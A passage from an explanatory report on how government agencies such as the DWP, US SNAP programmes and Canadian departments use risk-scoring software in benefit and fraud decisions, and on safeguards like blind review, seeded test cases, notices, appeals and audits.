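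The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if the employee refused the advance. A wrongful refusal therefore makes the model look better. Hiding from employees which cases were flagged and which are controls reduces this problem, because they then have less reason to be harsher on the flagged ones. It does not help if employees distrust the same kind of applicant that the model tends to flag.

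The assessment still found a fault in the model. People in some age groups were more likely than 35- to 44-year-olds to be referred, but employees were less likely to refuse them afterwards. The department decided to retrain the model.

At the DWP, random controls usually place only a small burden on innocent people. The median payment took one day longer for flagged requests that an employee then approved than for automatic approvals, though the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. In Amsterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports, welfare investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. An agency with such intrusive powers would do better to check its random controls using only the records it already holds.

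### Test files with known answers

A reviewer may clear a control case wrongly, and the agency may never find out. The agency can also use seeded test cases, for which it knows the right answer in advance. For example, it could take a closed file in which investigators cleared a clinic, change the names and dates, and return it to the queue as a new flag. A supervisor would intercept the reviewer's decision before it affected anyone. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

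If reviewers dismiss 60 of 100 seeded false flags, the agency can estimate that they catch about 60% of such flags, give or take 10 percentage points. With only 20 seeded flags, the margin would be about 21 points. The agency should also seed some proven fraud cases, because a reviewer who dismisses everything would get a perfect score on the false flags.

Reviewing 100 test files at 14 minutes each takes about 23 hours, and someone has to make the files convincing. The test fails if staff can recognise the files, for example because the telephone numbers do not work. The results are also misleading if every file contains the same simple mistake, since real false flags have many causes. Managers will learn more by using the results to improve procedures than by punishing individuals, which would give staff a reason to hunt for the test files.

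### Reasons, notice and appeal

Another safeguard is to require reviewers to justify any action in writing, without citing the score, before a case can proceed. To act against the clinic, which scored 95 out of 100, a reviewer would have to write that three therapists could not have given 2,000 sessions in a month, and explain how she knows there were only three.

Writing such reasons takes time, so the rule should cover confirmations as well as dismissals. Otherwise, confirming will become the quicker option. The rule fails when staff paste in standard paragraphs or ask a language model to write the reasons. It can also conceal the software's influence, because a decision that never mentions the score looks independent even if the score determined it. The agency therefore needs a separate log of what the software produced, when the reviewer saw it and whether she then changed her mind. The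 Ministry for Regulation says agencies must document AI's role clearly, partly because New Zealanders have a legal right to ask how officials reached a decision about them.

People can find a mistake more easily if they are told how software was used in their case. If the clinic's owner knows that software compared her billing per therapist with that of other clinics, she can point out that the insurer's staffing record is out of date. ACUS recommends that agencies tell people when a tool provided "a meaningful basis" for an action against them, as far as the law allows. A vague notice helps much less. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that Michigan tells applicants for food assistance that it may verify their information through data matching and review. Applicants could not tell from this that AI had read their file.

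Too much detail in the notice could help fraudsters stay below a threshold, but an agency can name the type of comparison without giving the threshold. If the agency hides the software's role from reviewers, they cannot write the notice, so the case management system has to add it after they decide.

An appeal that halts the sanction is the safeguard that most directly protects someone from a wrong decision. In US food assistance, a household that appeals in time can generally keep its existing benefits until the hearing decision, unless the state's approval of them expires first. If the household loses, it may have to repay the money.

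Suppose 100 households each receive $300 a month while they appeal, and 40 of them are right. The state pays $18,000 to the 60 households that were not entitled to it if the decisions take a month, and $108,000 if they take six. The agency therefore has a reason to decide quickly. Medicare has less reason to hurry, because a provider's revocation normally stays in force during an appeal.

Halting a sanction does not help people who never appeal, or rejected new applicants, who have no benefit to keep and must go without until an appeal succeeds. The DWP uses its ordinary appeal process for refused advances, although people can also apply for another advance.

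### Signs that the software decides

An agency has to look at several measures together to tell whether a tool has become the adjudicator. Suppose two offices use the same software and confirm the same share of its flags.

| Measure | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 90% | 90% |
| Median time per file | 4 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Appeals that succeed | 60% | 10% |
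| Same files confirmed by reviewers who do not know about the flag | 40% | 85% |
| Random unflagged files in which reviewers find a violation | 20% | 1% |

The agreement rate cannot distinguish between these offices, but the time spent on each file can if the agency knows how long the evidence takes to read. Case software can log that time automatically, though the log will overstate it when someone leaves a file open without working on it.

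Successful appeals are a warning that the agency may be making wrong decisions, but a low number of them is weak evidence that its decisions are sound, so the agency should also reopen a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

The most direct test is still the blind second review. The flag determines the result in about half of office A's files, but in only about one in twenty of office B's. This test requires a second review of every file in the sample. The agency can avoid the second review by showing reviewers the flag for a randomly chosen half of the files and hiding it for the rest.

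If about 1% of all cases involve a violation, at least 19 in 20 of office A's findings against unflagged people are wrong. Its reviewers may assume that every file in the queue is there for a reason.

No established threshold marks the point at which a tool is effectively deciding cases. The agency should still decide in advance which results would make it suspend the software, because it will be reluctant to suspend a tool it depends on. Karanicolas recommends that agencies plan how to manage failing systems so that they are willing to retire them. Agencies should also be careful about turning any single measure into a target, because reviewers told to disagree with 20% of flags can comply by dismissing every fifth one.

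### Food assistance and the price of an error

An agency's finances can work against all these safeguards. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million Americans buy food. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while the states run the programme. Under a law that President Trump signed in July 2025, most states whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits, depending on the rate.

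The new costs begin in October 2027. Nine states have already avoided them because their error rates are low enough (Lieb, 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*). The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, and 35 states could have to contribute if their rates do not improve (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). Michigan's rate was 9.89%. The state could owe $300 million and is spending $37.5 million to reduce its errors (McClallen, 2026, *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*).

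States have responded partly by buying AI. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, looks for errors and inconsistencies before staff approve a case. The state's health department told senators in March that the tool had made 17,500 such checks in three months. About 1,500 of them found more than $150,000 in potential errors, or roughly $100 each, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Blake reports that Nevada spent about $1 million on software from the data analysis company SAS that gives potential errors a risk score. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000. A SAS employee said such software had gone from "nice-to-have" to "must-have". Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning.

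The error rate covers overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional. It does not count cases where the state wrongly turned away eligible people. The federal government measures those cases separately, and they do not affect what a state has to pay.

Suppose a state pays $100 million in benefits, of which $10 million is overpaid. At that 10% error rate, it would have to contribute $15 million. Its software flags cases worth $20 million, which contain $6 million of the overpayments. If staff correct every flagged case, $4 million in errors remains out of $94 million, a rate of about 4%. If they deny every flagged case, $4 million remains out of $80 million, or 5%. Both rates are low enough to avoid the contribution. But denying the cases takes much less work, and families lose $14 million to which they were entitled, none of which counts toward the error rate.

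Something like this policy can arise without any official choosing it. A flag may lead a caseworker to ask for more pay stubs, and if the applicant misses the deadline, the case closes. A caseworker who hears about every overpayment but never about a wrongful denial will learn to keep making such requests.

The states reply that people still make the decisions. Blake reports that a spokesperson for Michigan's health department said, "The eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision." Nevada says its system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. An early check can also help recipients. It can spare them from having to repay money they have already spent, and it can reveal that a family is receiving too little.

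These replies do not remove the incentive, because caseworkers who are fully responsible for a decision still work for a state that pays for only one kind of mistake. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA's flags are wrong. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for records of inaccurate output, and wrote in its letter, quoted in *ACLU Raises Concerns, Wants Answers About Michigan’s Use of AI*, that the importance of AI's role "remains murky". There is no good evidence yet that the tools have increased wrongful denials, but few of the figures that would show an increase are public.

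When the US Agriculture Department's inspector general examined SNAP payments in Ohio and Georgia, both states complained that the methods "incorrectly identified" errors. Ohio got the initial estimate reduced by tens of millions of dollars, according to the Global Food Institute's *Stacy Dean Weighs In on Public Trust Amid SNAP Scrutiny*. A family whose application MiCARA flags has no government department to argue its case.

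A state could limit the danger by checking a random sample of denials as carefully as it checks payments, and by judging managers on the results of both checks. It could also try the software in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in the number of eligible people, as Amanda Renteria, who runs the nonprofit Code for America, suggested in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

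GovExec (2026) describes a tool that answers caseworkers' questions about policy, such as how a change in income affects a benefit, instead of flagging people as suspicious. It can be wrong, but it cites its sources, so caseworkers can check its answers.

### What Canada's register omits

Governments publish lists of AI systems so that outsiders can ask how agencies use them. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 organisations, and found that about 86% of the systems were designed for government employees. Fraud scores and border alerts are also tools for employees, but they affect people outside the government.

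The register's entries generally describe what a system can do and how much work it saves. They rarely explain how staff learn to use it, how uncertain its results are or how much freedom officials have to disagree with them. One border agency system draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The register contains almost nothing about how officers review these flags, so a reader cannot tell whether a match is advice or triggers a mandatory check.

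Das and colleagues also could not find Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications. It may be listed under another name, but an applicant who searched for the name used in news reports and court cases would not find it. Few entries mention a completed impact assessment, and the researchers cite a separate count of 303 automated government tools, only 4% of which had a public assessment.

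The study examined only the register's text, so some agencies may have good safeguards that they did not describe there. A register would be more useful if each entry for an enforcement tool included the median review time, the share of flags that staff reject and the results for random controls, none of which would reveal much to a fraudster.

The British record for the Universal Credit model describes the review process but omits the model's design, its training data and the scale of its use, under a legal exemption for law enforcement. Someone with access to confidential material therefore has to check these details on the public's behalf.

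### Auditors, courts and ombudsmen

Public auditors can often see information that an agency withholds from everyone else. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that Britain's National Audit Office raised the use of machine learning by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in its report on the department's accounts. A parliamentary committee then concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that the department promised to publish its analysis of bias. The fairness assessment that led the department to retrain the model appeared in July 2025.

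When checks are confidential, the public has to trust the checker. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, visited the DWP and inspected classified information about the model. IMA (2026) reports being assured that nationality is not a risk factor, but it could not publish the details. Even if that is right, leaving nationality out does not guarantee equal treatment, as the racial gap in US tax audits showed.

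Courts can force an agency to explain itself and order it to stop, but they usually hear about a system only after it has done harm. The lawyer Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut the hours of home care for thousands of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. He told Axios he learned during the case that the state had not estimated how large the cuts would be, and that for the first year and a half it had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically". An internal review could have found both problems before the software affected anyone.

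Big Brother Watch says the DWP went to court to keep details of its model's data risks secret.

An ombudsman can investigate a complaint from someone who cannot afford a lawyer, and can notice when many complaints have the same cause. But ombudsmen can usually only recommend changes. The Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of the families in Eindhoven in 2017, and the highest court did not abandon the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

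All three depend on the agency's records. If nobody logged when a reviewer saw the score, an auditor cannot determine how it influenced the decision. With good logs, the auditor, rather than the office under review, could choose the random sample of unappealed decisions to reopen.
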